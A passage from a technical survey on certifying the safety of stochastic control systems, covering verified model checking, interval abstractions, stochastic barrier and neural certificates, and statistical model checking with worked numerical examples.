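Chatterjee and colleagues proved their checker correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, and extended Storm to produce the certificates. They certified results for 396 of 447 benchmark problems, with limits of 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory per attempt. The checker usually finished within 30 seconds on models of up to about a million states, but producing a certificate usually took too long for models with more than ten million. Ordinary interval iteration yielded many invalid certificates because tiny rounding errors violated the inequalities.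 *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to several requirements at once.

Kohlen and colleagues instead verified the algorithm's code. Their Isabelle/HOL proof runs from the definition of an MDP down to low-level code, which always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. On 49 benchmark problems with between one million and 100 million states, the verified code matched the speed of unverified versions. The parts of the tool that read and simplify the model remain unverified, so a mistake there could still make the result wrong. Neither remedy can show whether the probabilities in the model match the real system.

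### Dividing a continuous state space into cells

A position or a temperature can take infinitely many values, so no table can list them all. Abstraction divides the safe set into cells and treats each cell as one state. The probability of moving from one cell to another depends on where in the first cell the system is, so the analyst computes the lowest and highest probabilities over that cell and uses them as the bounds in an interval Markov model.

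The earlier drifting system, x′ = x + v, has a safe set from −1 to 1. With cells 0.1 wide, one cell covers 0.8 to 0.9. The probability of leaving the safe set in the next step is 0.023 from x = 0.8 and 0.159 from x = 0.9, so the cell's interval in the model is 0.023 to 0.159. With cells 0.02 wide, the cell from 0.88 to 0.90 has a narrower interval, 0.115 to 0.159.

To solve such a model, the analyst adds an inner step to the recursion:

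pₙ(i) = minimum over actions of the maximum over t of Σ tⱼ × pₙ₋₁(j)

Here t is any list of probabilities that adds up to 1 and lies within the intervals for cell i and the chosen action. Robust Markov models generalize this by allowing sets of probability distributions other than those defined by one interval per successor, and the same recursion applies to them.

The maximum is easy to find when the probabilities are given as intervals. For example, an engineer may know the probabilities for gentle steering at the edge only within ranges of 0.45 to 0.55 for the centre, 0.43 to 0.53 for the edge and 0.01 to 0.03 for off the taxiway. The highest risk at the edge with one step left is 0.03. With two steps left, the engineer starts from the lower ends, which add up to 0.89, and assigns the remaining 0.11 to the riskiest successors first. This adds 0.02 to the probability of leaving the taxiway,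 which raises it to its upper limit, and 0.09 to the probability of staying at the edge. The worst-case probabilities are therefore 0.45 for the centre, 0.52 for the edge and 0.03 for off the taxiway, and the risk is 0.03 + 0.52 × 0.03, or about 4.6%. Minimising at both steps gives 1.4%. The exact figure for the original table, 2.96%, lies between them.

This bracket is safe but can be wide, because the worst-case list may combine probabilities that no single point in the cell produces. Narrower cells tighten it. For the drifting system over ten steps, Laurenti and Lahijanian obtained a guaranteed safety probability of about 0.75 with 20 cells and 0.975 with 100. The true value is 0.9884, and the best barrier-function result was 0.8386. They also prove that the bound converges to the true value as the cells shrink.

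If the interval for a transition's probability includes 0, the transition may be impossible. Over an unlimited horizon, whether it can happen can change the probability of failure from 0 to 1. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses this problem for systems whose noise distribution is unknown. Under one of its assumptions, sampling enough trajectories ensures that each transition has either a probability of exactly 0 or an interval with a lower bound above 0.

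### How far abstraction scales

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 cells per variable, the totals are as follows.

| State variables | Cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 million |
| 4 | 100 million |
| 6 | 1 trillion |
| 12 | 10²⁴ |

A model with four variables is already as large as the largest in the benchmarks of Kohlen and colleagues. A model of an aircraft's position, velocity, orientation and rates of rotation has twelve. As variables are added, the number of transitions grows even faster than the number of cells, because noise can carry the system from one cell to many others.

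*DARSY* (2026), which presents a tool of the same name, illustrates the computation required with a temperature-control problem. The controller must bring a single temperature into a target range while avoiding unsafe values. The tool is not given the dynamics and estimates the intervals from sampled transitions, so its guarantees also depend on statistical confidence. Its interval MDP has 1,002 states, two actions and 741,000 transitions, or about 370 successors for each state and action. A more detailed variant, the 2IMDP, has a third more transitions. The times below cover both building the model and finding a policy.

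| Samples | Interval MDP: guaranteed success | Time | 2IMDP: guaranteed success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.9 s | 0 | 2.9 s |
| 10,000 | 0 | 7.5 s | 0.251 | 13.6 s |
| 100,000 | 0 | 85.7 s | 0.738 | 110.6 s |

A controller can perform well even when its guaranteed probability of success is 0. The policy from the 2IMDP with 1,000 samples had a guarantee of 0 but succeeded in 99.6% of simulated runs. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) found a similar pattern in its benchmarks, where the simulated success rate was consistently closer to the upper bound than to the lower one. On a larger problem, *DARSY* took 171 seconds to build the 2IMDP from 10,000 samples and 4,988 seconds from 100,000, partly because the model no longer fit in 24 GB of memory.

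*ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Abate, Blom and colleagues, 2019) describes the abstraction tools FAUST² and StocHy. FAUST² turns a continuous model into a finite one, which it can pass to PRISM or Storm, while StocHy builds interval MDPs. *Stochastic Models*, the report on a friendly competition in summer 2025, introduced simplified benchmarks to help compare tools that had not been directly comparable.

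Researchers reduce the computation required by exploiting what they know about a system. For example, *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2024) can get tighter bounds with less computation if the kernel is a product of separate factors. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) relies on engineering judgement instead. In its example, a car approaches an obstacle and must stop more than 5 metres short of it. The brakes can engage only if a neural network has detected the obstacle in at least two of the last three images. In the model, detection is more likely at short range and depends on recent detections.

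When distance and speed are divided into cells, each braking command can lead to several next cells, and the model checker has to consider them all. Cleaveland and colleagues assume that being further from the obstacle is safer, so they delete the transitions to safer cells and keep those to less safe ones. This made model checking about ten times faster. The assumption can fail because a car slightly closer to the obstacle may detect it better. The result is then no longer a proven bound, though the method still never overestimated safety in their experiments.

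### Deterministic policies and fixed seeds

The recursion also implies that a controller does not need randomness to be as safe as possible. A random policy's risk in any state is a weighted average of the risks of its actions, so it is never lower than the risk of the safest available action. For continuous systems over a finite horizon, Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that a deterministic policy using only the current state and the step number achieves the highest possible probability of safety. They assume that the set of actions is closed and bounded, like the rudder angles between two mechanical stops, and that the transition probabilities change at a limited rate as the state or action changes.

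The theorem assumes that the controller knows the exact state, but a controller that relies on a camera may be unable to distinguish two states that call for different actions. The theorem also guarantees only that a best deterministic policy exists, and removing the randomness from a particular controller can make it worse. Suppose that, at the edge, a trained controller steers hard with probability 0.51 and gently with probability 0.49. Its risk over 100 steps is about 50%, but the risk rises to 60% if it always takes its more probable action.

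Fixing a component's random seed also turns a random policy into a deterministic one, whose risk depends on the seed. The controller that tosses a coin at the edge has a risk of 0.6% over two steps from the centre. Only one toss can affect the outcome in so short a run, and a fixed seed determines it in advance. About half the seeds produce gentle steering and a risk of 0.2%, and the others produce hard steering and a risk of 1.0%. More generally, if the random numbers are independent of everything else in the system, the random policy's risk is the average risk over all seeds. An engineer who picks a seed without analysing it may get a policy that is safer or more dangerous than average.

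The environment also remains random, so a proof about the whole system still has to handle a probability distribution over successor states. A fixed seed lets engineers replay a failure exactly if they have recorded the inputs, but it can make model checking harder because the action now depends on the internal state of the random number generator, which the model has to include. Averaging over the coin tosses instead keeps the taxiing model at three states.

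## Certifying an expected-value condition at every state

A supermartingale certificate does not need a grid, so it avoids the 10²⁴ cells of the twelve-variable aircraft model. Like the barrier certificate of a deterministic system, it is a function of the state, and the proof is a one-step condition that holds at every safe state. The proof does not require following whole runs or computing a separate probability for each number of steps. Others can check the function without knowing how it was found, and the same function works for an hour or a day, with only a multiplication to redo. A polynomial of degree 4 in twelve variables has 1,820 coefficients, which a computer can handle.

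The idea comes from stability theory. Engineers show that a deterministic system settles down by finding a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step. In a noisy system the quantity sometimes rises by chance, so Harold Kushner, in *Stochastic Stability and Control* (1967), required instead that it fall on average. Laurenti and Lahijanian cite that book for the conditions behind stochastic barrier functions. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas turned the idea into a method for verifying safety, described in full in their 2007 paper on worst-case and stochastic safety. The method bounds the probability that a continuous-time system ever becomes unsafe. Steinhardt and Tedrake (2012) treated finite horizons, and Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2021) gave the discrete-time version that most later work uses.

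### The bound for a finite horizon

A function B of the state is a stochastic barrier function, with constants η and β that are zero or positive, if

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state,
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state,
- B(x) ≤ η at every start state, and
- E[B(x′)] ≤ B(x) + β at every safe state,

where E[B(x′)] is the average of B over the successors x′ of x, weighted by their probabilities. The theorem is that the system becomes unsafe within H steps with probability at most η + βH.

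The proof uses the same backward recursion as model checking. Let pₙ(x) be the probability of failing within n steps from x. The claim is that pₙ(x) ≤ B(x) + nβ for every n. For n = 0 it holds because p₀ is 1 on unsafe states, where B is at least 1, and 0 on safe states, where B is at least 0. Now suppose it holds for n − 1. If x is unsafe, pₙ(x) is 1 and B(x) is already at least 1. If x is safe, then

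pₙ(x) = E[pₙ₋₁(x′)] ≤ E[B(x′)] + (n − 1)β ≤ B(x) + β + (n − 1)β = B(x) + nβ

The first inequality is the claim for n − 1, and the second is the fourth condition. B is at most η at a start state, so the bound after H steps is η + βH.

The check on the one-step exit probability is a special case. If B is 1 on unsafe states and 0 on safe ones, then η is 0 and β is the highest probability of leaving the safe set in one step. The theorem then reduces to the union bound, which gave a risk of about 1% an hour for the system that halves its distance from the path. Improving on this bound requires a better choice of B on the safe states.

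### Ville's inequality and unlimited runs

If β is 0, the bound is η for every horizon, so it also holds for a run that never ends. This is a case of an inequality that the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939. The inequality applies to any nonnegative supermartingale, a sequence that is never negative and whose expected next value, given everything so far, never exceeds its present value. The probability that such a sequence ever reaches a level c is at most its starting value divided by c. For example, a gambler who starts with one euro, plays only fair games and cannot borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100 euros.

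For safety, the quantity is B along the run and the level is 1. The fourth condition covers only safe states, so we freeze the run when it first becomes unsafe. Xue (2024) recounts in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* that Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas built their guarantee from Ville's inequality and this frozen process.

A climbing robot illustrates the unlimited bound. At each step it moves up one rung with probability 3/4 and slips back one with probability 1/4, and there is a drop at rung 0. Let B be (1/3)ᵏ at rung k. The expected value of B after a step is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 3 = 1 times its present value, so β is 0. Since B is 1 at the drop, the probability of ever falling from rung 10 is at most (1/3)¹⁰ = 1/59,049, on a ladder of any length. The bound holds for any number of steps because the robot moves upward on average.

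The halving system, however, is certain to leave the safe set eventually, so any function that satisfies the conditions with β = 0 must be at least 1 everywhere, which makes the resulting bound trivial. A useful certificate for this system needs a positive β and a finite time horizon.

### How much depends on the function

For the halving system, x′ = 0.5x + w with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the obvious candidate is B = x², which is 0 at the start and at least 1 outside the safe set from −1 to 1. Its expected value after one step is 0.25x² + 0.01, so the expected rise is 0.01 − 0.75x². This is largest at x = 0, which gives β = 0.01. The bound on the risk over H steps is therefore 0.01 × H, which reaches 100% after 100 steps, or ten seconds.

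This calculation leaves out most of the system's pull towards the centre. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) reviews an older bound that partly accounts for it, for functions that satisfy E[B(x′)] ≤ B(x)/α + β with α at least 1. For x², α is 4 and β is 0.01, and the bound from a start at 0 becomes 1 − 0.99ᴴ. That is 63% after 100 steps instead of 100%, but after an hour it is again practically 100%. The expected value of x² never exceeds 0.0133, which limits the chance of being outside the safe set at any one step to 1.3%. That alone gives no useful bound on the chance of leaving the set at some point during the 36,000 steps in an hour.

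A steeper function does far better. Let B = exp(30(x² − 1)), which is 1 at the edges of the safe set and larger beyond them. For a normally distributed number X with mean m and standard deviation s,

E[exp(aX²)] = exp(am²/(1 − 2as²)) / √(1 − 2as²), provided that 2as² is below 1.

Here a = 30, m = 0.5x and s = 0.1, so 1 − 2as² = 0.4 and

E[B(x′)] = e⁻³⁰ × 1.58 × exp(18.75x²)

Subtracting B(x) = e⁻³⁰ × exp(30x²) gives the expected rise. It is largest at x = 0, because the second exponential grows faster than the first. So β = 0.58 × e⁻³⁰, or 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The starting value η is e⁻³⁰, or 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is negligible beside βH. Over 36,000 steps the risk is at most 2.0 × 10⁻⁹, about five million times smaller than the best bound available from the one-step check.

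The number 30 is itself a choice, and other values of a in exp(a(x² − 1)) give very different results.

| Function | β | Bound on the risk in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.01 | none |
| a = 10 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 19% |
| a = 20 | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| a = 30 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| a = 35 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| a = 37 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| a = 40 | above 1 | none |

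An ordinary disturbance that moves the state from 0 to 0.1 raises x² by 0.01, a hundredth of the way to the failure level, although the risk of failure has hardly changed. The same disturbance raises the function with a = 30 by only 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. A good barrier is almost flat where the system spends most of its time and climbs steeply near the edge, much as the true probability of failure does. But if it climbs too steeply, as it does above a = 37.5, rare large disturbances near the edge raise the average by more than the pull towards the centre lowers it.

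Even the bound in the best row is about 330 times the 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ from the exact distribution, and set erosion could certify 3.7 × 10⁻¹² for the same system. A bad bound from a certificate is not evidence that the system is dangerous, because the system, the noise and the theorem are the same in every row and the guarantee still ranges from none to less than one failure in ten billion hours.

### Searching with sums of squares

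For a system with polynomial dynamics, an engineer can fix the degree of a polynomial barrier and have a computer search for its coefficients. The barrier's expected value after a step is another polynomial in x, whose coefficients depend on the averages of w², w⁴ and so on. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, these averages are σ², 3σ⁴ and, in general, 1 × 3 × … × (n − 1) × σⁿ for even n. With B = x⁴ in the halving system, the expected value is 0.0625x⁴ + 0.015x² + 0.0003 and β is 0.00036. This β is 28 times smaller than for x², but the resulting bound is still useless after five minutes.

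Each barrier condition requires some polynomial q to be nonnegative on some set. As in the deterministic case, the program requires a sum of squares instead. To restrict a condition to the safe set, Chen and colleagues describe that set by a polynomial s that is nonnegative exactly on that set, such as 1 − x². They then require q − ξs to be a sum of squares, where ξ is itself an unknown sum of squares. Since ξs is nonnegative on the safe set, q must be nonnegative there too, though it may be negative elsewhere. The solver chooses all the coefficients together to minimize η + βH.

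The same paper shows that the usual conditions are stricter than necessary on unsafe states. Relaxing them gave tighter bounds in one of the paper's two examples and identical bounds in the other, so the extra strictness was not the main reason the bounds were loose. The shape of the safe set can matter more. In *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) gave a two-dimensional version of the halving system a non-convex safe set, where the straight line between two safe points can pass through unsafe ones. Over ten steps, a sum-of-squares barrier of degree 30 guaranteed a safety probability of only 0.075. A neural network barrier guaranteed 0.93 but took an hour instead of 197 seconds.

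### Neural certificates

Neural networks can represent functions that polynomials of manageable degree cannot, and they suit systems whose controller is also a neural network. In 2022, Lechner, Žikelić, Chatterjee and Henzinger used them to certify that noisy control systems are stable. In 2023, Žikelić and colleagues introduced certificates for reach-avoid requirements, under which the system must reach a target set without first entering an unsafe one.

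Training alone does not prove that the conditions hold at every state, since a network that meets them at a million sampled states may violate them at another. The method therefore alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner adjusts the network to reduce the violations at sampled states. The verifier then tries to prove the conditions for all states and, if it fails, returns the states where they do not hold as new training data. The learner may also change the controller, in which case the final proof applies only to the changed controller.

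To prove that the system reaches the target safely with probability at least ρ, Žikelić and colleagues look for a positive function V with these properties:

- V is at most 1 at every start state,
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state, and
- the expected value of V falls by at least a fixed amount ε in each step, at every state outside the target where V is below 1/(1 − ρ).

Multiplying V by 1 − ρ turns it into a stochastic barrier function with η = 1 − ρ and β = 0, so Ville's inequality limits the risk of V reaching the unsafe level to 1 − ρ. V cannot keep falling by ε in expectation forever without becoming negative, so the run must reach the target unless V first climbs to the unsafe level.

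The verifier can evaluate the network only at the points of a grid. To cover the states in between, it uses a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast a function can change with distance. If the expected decrease at a grid point exceeds the most it could shrink within that point's cell, the condition holds throughout the cell. Certifying a higher probability ρ requires a steeper function, and therefore smaller cells. Between the start states and the unsafe states, V must rise from 1 to 10 for ρ = 0.9 and from 1 to a million for ρ = 0.999999.

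In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024), Badings, Koops and colleagues avoid the climb by training the network to represent the logarithm of V. The logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the minimum slope is about 72,000 times lower. In the halving system, for example, the logarithm of the barrier is the parabola 30(x² − 1). If V now stands for the logarithm, the condition on each step becomes log E[exp(V(x′))] ≤ V(x) − ε. This is harder to satisfy than a decrease in the expected value of the same V, but Badings and colleagues found that the benefit of the lower slope outweighed this difficulty. They also computed tighter Lipschitz constants and refined the grid only where a finer one could repair a failed check. With these changes they consistently verified reach-avoid probabilities as high as 99.9999%, orders of magnitude closer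 to certainty than earlier neural certificates.

That figure covers one attempt to reach the target and not what happens afterwards, so it isn't comparable with an hourly failure rate. The method also assumes that the states and the noise are bounded, so the tails of a Gaussian have to be cut off. The controllers also have to be small enough to analyse. Neustroev and colleagues observe that networks for control are typically much smaller than those for vision or language, which helps make such proofs feasible. A driving model that writes out its reasoning before it steers doesn't have this size advantage.

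All these certificates describe systems that move in steps and don't cover what happens between steps. Neustroev and colleagues proved the first neural certificates for noisy systems in continuous time. They replace the expected change over one step with the expected rate of change at an instant, which depends on the first and second derivatives of the network. The distinction matters because a system that loses half its value at each step decays at a rate of ln 2, about 0.69, while the continuous equation with the same coefficient decays at a rate of 0.5. Their verifier divides the state space into cells, computes bounds on the network and its derivatives in each, and splits any cell where the bounds are too loose. They report verification times for two systems, each with only two state variables. For an inverted pendulum with a neural controller, a run needed about three verifications,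 which took 15 seconds each on average. For a system of two coupled variables whose noise grows with their size, a run needed about eleven verifications of 21 seconds each.

### Barriers and abstractions compared

Laurenti and Lahijanian show that stochastic barriers and abstraction approximate the same backward recursion, but only abstraction is guaranteed to converge to the true probability. In their tests on the drifting system, raising the degree of a polynomial barrier helped little beyond degree 8. The guaranteed safety probability rose from 0.001 at degree 2 to 0.8379 at degree 8, then reached only 0.8386 at degrees 12 and 16. The true value is 0.9884. A neural barrier with two hidden layers of 32 neurons guaranteed 0.802.

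The barrier bounds do not reach the exact probability because of β, the largest expected increase at any safe state. The bound adds β at every step, as if the run were always at the worst state. A more flexible polynomial cannot remove this gap. A barrier that also depends on the number of steps left could, because the exact probability pₙ(x) satisfies the condition with equality. But this requires finding a separate function for every step, which makes the certificate much less simple.

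To achieve its accuracy, abstraction must solve a small linear program for each cell at each step, whereas a barrier takes one optimisation, whatever the horizon. This advantage shrinks as the barrier function becomes more complex. A polynomial of degree 16 in twelve variables has 30 million coefficients, and the time needed to prove that a neural barrier meets the conditions grows exponentially with the number of variables. Laurenti and Lahijanian conclude that the two approaches complement each other and that the choice should depend on the application.

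Mazouz and colleagues construct piecewise-constant barriers by dividing the safe set into cells, as in an abstraction, and finding a single number bᵢ for each cell i. The expected value of the barrier is then the sum of these numbers, each weighted by the probability of moving to its cell, plus the probability of leaving the safe set. A linear program finds the best numbers, even if the dynamics are not polynomial. On the two-dimensional system with the non-convex safe set, this barrier matched the neural network's 0.93 in 69 seconds instead of an hour. The method also handled systems with eight state variables.

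*Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) extends the linear program so that it also chooses the controller's action in each cell. All the paper's guarantees are for 50 steps.

| System | Cells | Guaranteed safety | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, convex safe set | 100 | 0.98 | 2.4 s |
| Two variables, with an obstacle | 100 | 0.96 | 3.2 s |
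| Temperatures of three rooms | 900 | 0.95 | 497 s |
| Wheeled robot, four variables | 2,400 | 0.95 | 3,946 s |

In simulation, 6 of 500 runs of the second system hit the obstacle, a rate of 1.2% against a guaranteed maximum of 4%. None of the 500 runs failed in the other systems. The robot's time step is 0.01 seconds, so the 95% guarantee, which took more than an hour to compute, covers half a second of driving. Certificates of 99.9999% and of 2 × 10⁻⁹ an hour exist, but for systems much simpler than most that engineers want to certify.

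### Conditions that are both sufficient and necessary

A search for a barrier can fail even when a suitable one exists. Xue proves that a system stays safe forever with probability at least p if and only if some barrier satisfies the conditions with β = 0 and has a value of at most 1 − p at the start.

The bound above proves one direction. For the other, let V(x) be the probability of ever failing from x. V is never negative, equals 1 on unsafe states, and at a safe state equals its expected value after one step. V is therefore a barrier, and the bound it gives is exact. As with the corresponding function for deterministic systems, writing V down would require already knowing the failure probability that the certificate is supposed to bound. For the halving system, V is 1 everywhere, so the theorem holds but gives no useful bound.

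V may also have jumps, which a polynomial or a network with smooth activation functions cannot reproduce. Three papers from 2026 therefore look for sufficient and necessary conditions on continuous or smooth functions. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* uses continuous functions for discrete-time systems. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* uses smooth functions for continuous-time systems. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* covers safety over a finite horizon, where a constant β leaves the gap that Laurenti and Lahijanian measured.

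### Requirements beyond staying safe

Many requirements involve more than avoiding a set of states. A patrolling drone may have to keep returning to its charger and land within some time of any warning. Such requirements belong to a broad class called omega-regular, and a finite-state machine called an automaton can track each one. The automaton reads the run as it unfolds and records which parts of the requirement are still outstanding. The run meets the requirement if the automaton visits accepting states infinitely often. A certificate can then be a function of both the system's state and the automaton's state, again with conditions on single steps.

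Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024) gave certificates of this kind for requirements that hold with probability 1, a standard few noisy systems meet. Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, were the first to cover all omega-regular requirements for any probability p.

The running example of Henzinger and colleagues is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3. Each step is a random number between −2 and 1, so the walk moves left by 0.5 on average, but it stops for good if it ever passes 100. The requirement is that it visits zero or below infinitely often. Two expected-value arguments show that it almost certainly does. The position falls on average, so a walk that never passes 100 keeps returning to zero or below. The function exp(1.54(x − 100)) never rises on average, is at least 1 beyond 100 and is about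 10⁻⁶⁵ at the start, so by Ville's inequality the probability of ever passing 100 is at most about 10⁻⁶⁵. Their certificate extends this reasoning to any omega-regular requirement, and their software searches for such a certificate automatically when the dynamics and the controller are polynomial. They tested it on random walks like this one, which are much simpler than a patrolling drone.

Some requirements compare a run with other runs that might have happened. For example, a controller that acts on an estimate of the state needs sensor readings that are informative enough. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems*, call a system approximately detectable if, with at least a given probability, every run that would have produced nearly the same readings ends close to the true state. They track pairs of runs together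 with an automaton, which reduces the problem to reaching certain combined states. A stochastic barrier function on those combined states then bounds the probability.

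## Bounding the failure probability from samples

The proofs so far start from a formula or table for the transition kernel. Nobody can write one down for a driving model that reasons in words before it steers, or for the images that a taxiing aircraft's camera will capture. Engineers can still run such a system many times, usually in a simulator, and use the number of failures to bound the failure probability without knowing anything about the component's internals.

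The number of runs also doesn't depend on the size of the state space, so a system with twelve variables needs no more runs than a system with one, whereas abstraction takes more work as variables are added. As Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, simulation uses constant memory, and in competitions that accept statistical answers it can easily beat tools that explore every state.

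### Simulate, judge, bound

In statistical model checking, a simulator produces random runs, a checker decides whether each run meets the requirement, and a statistical procedure uses the tally to bound the failure probability. *Statistical Model Checking for Safety Critical Hybrid Systems*, by Kim, Kim and Kim, applies this method to a car engine's fuel controller, whose simulation model translates into 8,266 lines of C. Sensor faults occur at random and last one second each. The requirement is that the fuel flow never stops for a full second during the first 100 seconds. The checker needs only the recorded fuel rate, so the controller's complexity does not affect the check.

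The limit of 100 seconds guarantees a verdict on every run. Without a limit, a run that has not failed yet may still fail later. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer et al., 2026) gives the example of tossing a coin until it shows heads. The probability of eventually seeing heads is 1 if the coin can land heads and 0 if it can't, and no finite series of tails can show which is the case. Claims about unlimited runs therefore need extra knowledge, such as which transitions are possible or a lower bound on their probabilities.

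For the last step, let p be the true failure probability and p̂ the fraction of n independent runs that failed. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that p̂ is wrong by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to at most δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The result is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee that the estimate is within ε of the true value, with confidence 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, ln(2/δ) is 3.69, so an error of 0.01 takes about 18,400 runs and an error of 0.001 takes 1.84 million. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% has a much smaller effect, increasing the number of runs for an error of 0.01 only to about 72,500.

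### When no run fails

Hoeffding's inequality gives an unnecessarily wide interval for systems that rarely fail. It uses the same margin for every failure probability p, so the margin has to be wide enough for p = 0.5, where the number of observed failures varies most. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval instead, which uses the exact distribution of that number and is much narrower when p is near 0.

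A system with failure probability p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of completing n runs without a failure. An engineer who observes no failures can rule out, at 95% confidence, every p for which this probability is below 0.05. The exact upper bound is the largest remaining p, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n because ln 20 is about 3.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound from Hoeffding's inequality | Exact upper bound |
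|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.030% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12% | 0.00030% |

Many tools use neither method. Budde and colleagues found that tools commonly use an interval based on the normal approximation, which contains the true value less often than its stated confidence level. The textbook 95% interval has a margin of 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). With no failures, p̂ is 0, so the margin is also 0 and the interval contains only a failure probability of 0. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, so with that sample size the interval would miss the true failure probability at least 37% of the time.

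These bounds assume that the runs are independent and that the simulator draws starting states, noise and environmental conditions from the distributions they will have in operation. They also apply only to a single fixed policy. If some choices remain open, as in an MDP, simulating whole runs is not enough, and the analyst has to estimate the transition probabilities and solve the resulting interval Markov model.

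### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

Often the engineer only wants to know whether the failure probability is acceptable. Younes and Simmons brought a test by the statistician Abraham Wald into model checking for this purpose. The engineer picks an acceptable failure rate, an unacceptable one, and the permitted chances of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting the system. After every run, the test divides the probability of the results so far at the unacceptable rate by their probability at the acceptable rate. It accepts the system once this ratio is low enough and rejects it once the ratio is high enough.

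A sequential probability ratio test can compare an acceptable rate of 1 failure per 1,000 runs with an unacceptable rate of 2, with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a system at the first rate and a 5% chance of wrongly accepting one at the second. Every failure doubles the likelihood ratio, and every success lowers it by about 0.1%. The test accepts the system if the ratio falls to 1/19 and rejects it if the ratio reaches 19. A system that never fails passes after about 2,940 runs, and each failure along the way adds about 690 more. For a system exactly at the acceptable rate, the test takes about 8,600 runs on average, while a test with its length set in advance would need about 15,700 runs and accept up to 22 failures. The sequential test doesn't estimate the failure rate, and it may either accept or reject a system whose true rate lies between the two limits.

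Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches on the fuel controller. They tested whether the requirement holds with probability at least 0.5, with a margin of 0.03 on either side and error probabilities of 10%. The fixed plan required 455 runs, although about 255 were enough to settle the outcome, while the sequential test took 27 on average. The saving was smaller when the threshold was closer to the true probability. At a threshold of 0.9, the fixed plan required 161 runs and the sequential test took 108.

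At a threshold of 0.99, the two tests gave opposite verdicts in all five repetitions. Adding a margin of 0.03 to that threshold would give an upper limit of 1.02, which is not a valid probability. If a program uses that limit in Wald's formula, a single failure makes the ratio negative, which is low enough for the test to accept. A tool for safety cases should reject settings that put the upper limit above 1.

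Stopping early is valid only with a test designed for it. If an engineer recomputes an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stops when it looks good, the result is more likely to be misleading, because every recomputation is another chance for error. Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in most earlier methods that learn an MDP from samples. Those methods repeatedly collect data, compute intervals and solve the model until the answer is precise enough, but they allow the full permitted error probability in every round. Dividing that probability among the rounds fixes the mistake but makes every interval wider. Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. Their tool needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best.

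### Simulating rare failures

Plain simulation needs roughly 100/p runs to estimate a failure probability p to within about 10% of its value, or 100 million runs if p is one in a million. Two older techniques make failures more frequent in the simulation and then correct the estimate to account for this.

Importance sampling changes the noise distribution to make failures more frequent. In the halving system, a run at distance 0.5 leaves the safe set in the next step with probability 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so plain simulation would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ tries. If the simulator instead draws noise with mean 0.75, half the tries end in failure. It weights each failure by the true probability density of its noise value divided by the altered density, and gives all other tries a weight of zero. The average weight over all tries is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, and about 900 tries give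 the same accuracy.

Splitting divides the path to failure into stages without changing the noise distribution. If a one-in-a-million failure requires passing six levels, each with probability 1/10, the simulator can estimate the probability of each stage by starting many runs from the states in which earlier runs reached the previous level. In the ideal case, about 32,000 partial runs replace the 100 million full runs that direct simulation needs.

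Importance sampling and splitting both depend on knowledge of the system. Importance sampling requires the density of the noise, which is not known for camera images. Splitting requires a measure of how close a run is to failing, and it does not help if the component jumps straight from normal behavior to failure. A poor choice of sampling distribution or closeness measure can also miss one way of failing, which makes the estimate too low with no visible sign of the error. The usual error margins for both techniques come from the normal approximation, so they carry no PAC guarantee unless the analyst can also bound the weights.

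### Conformal prediction

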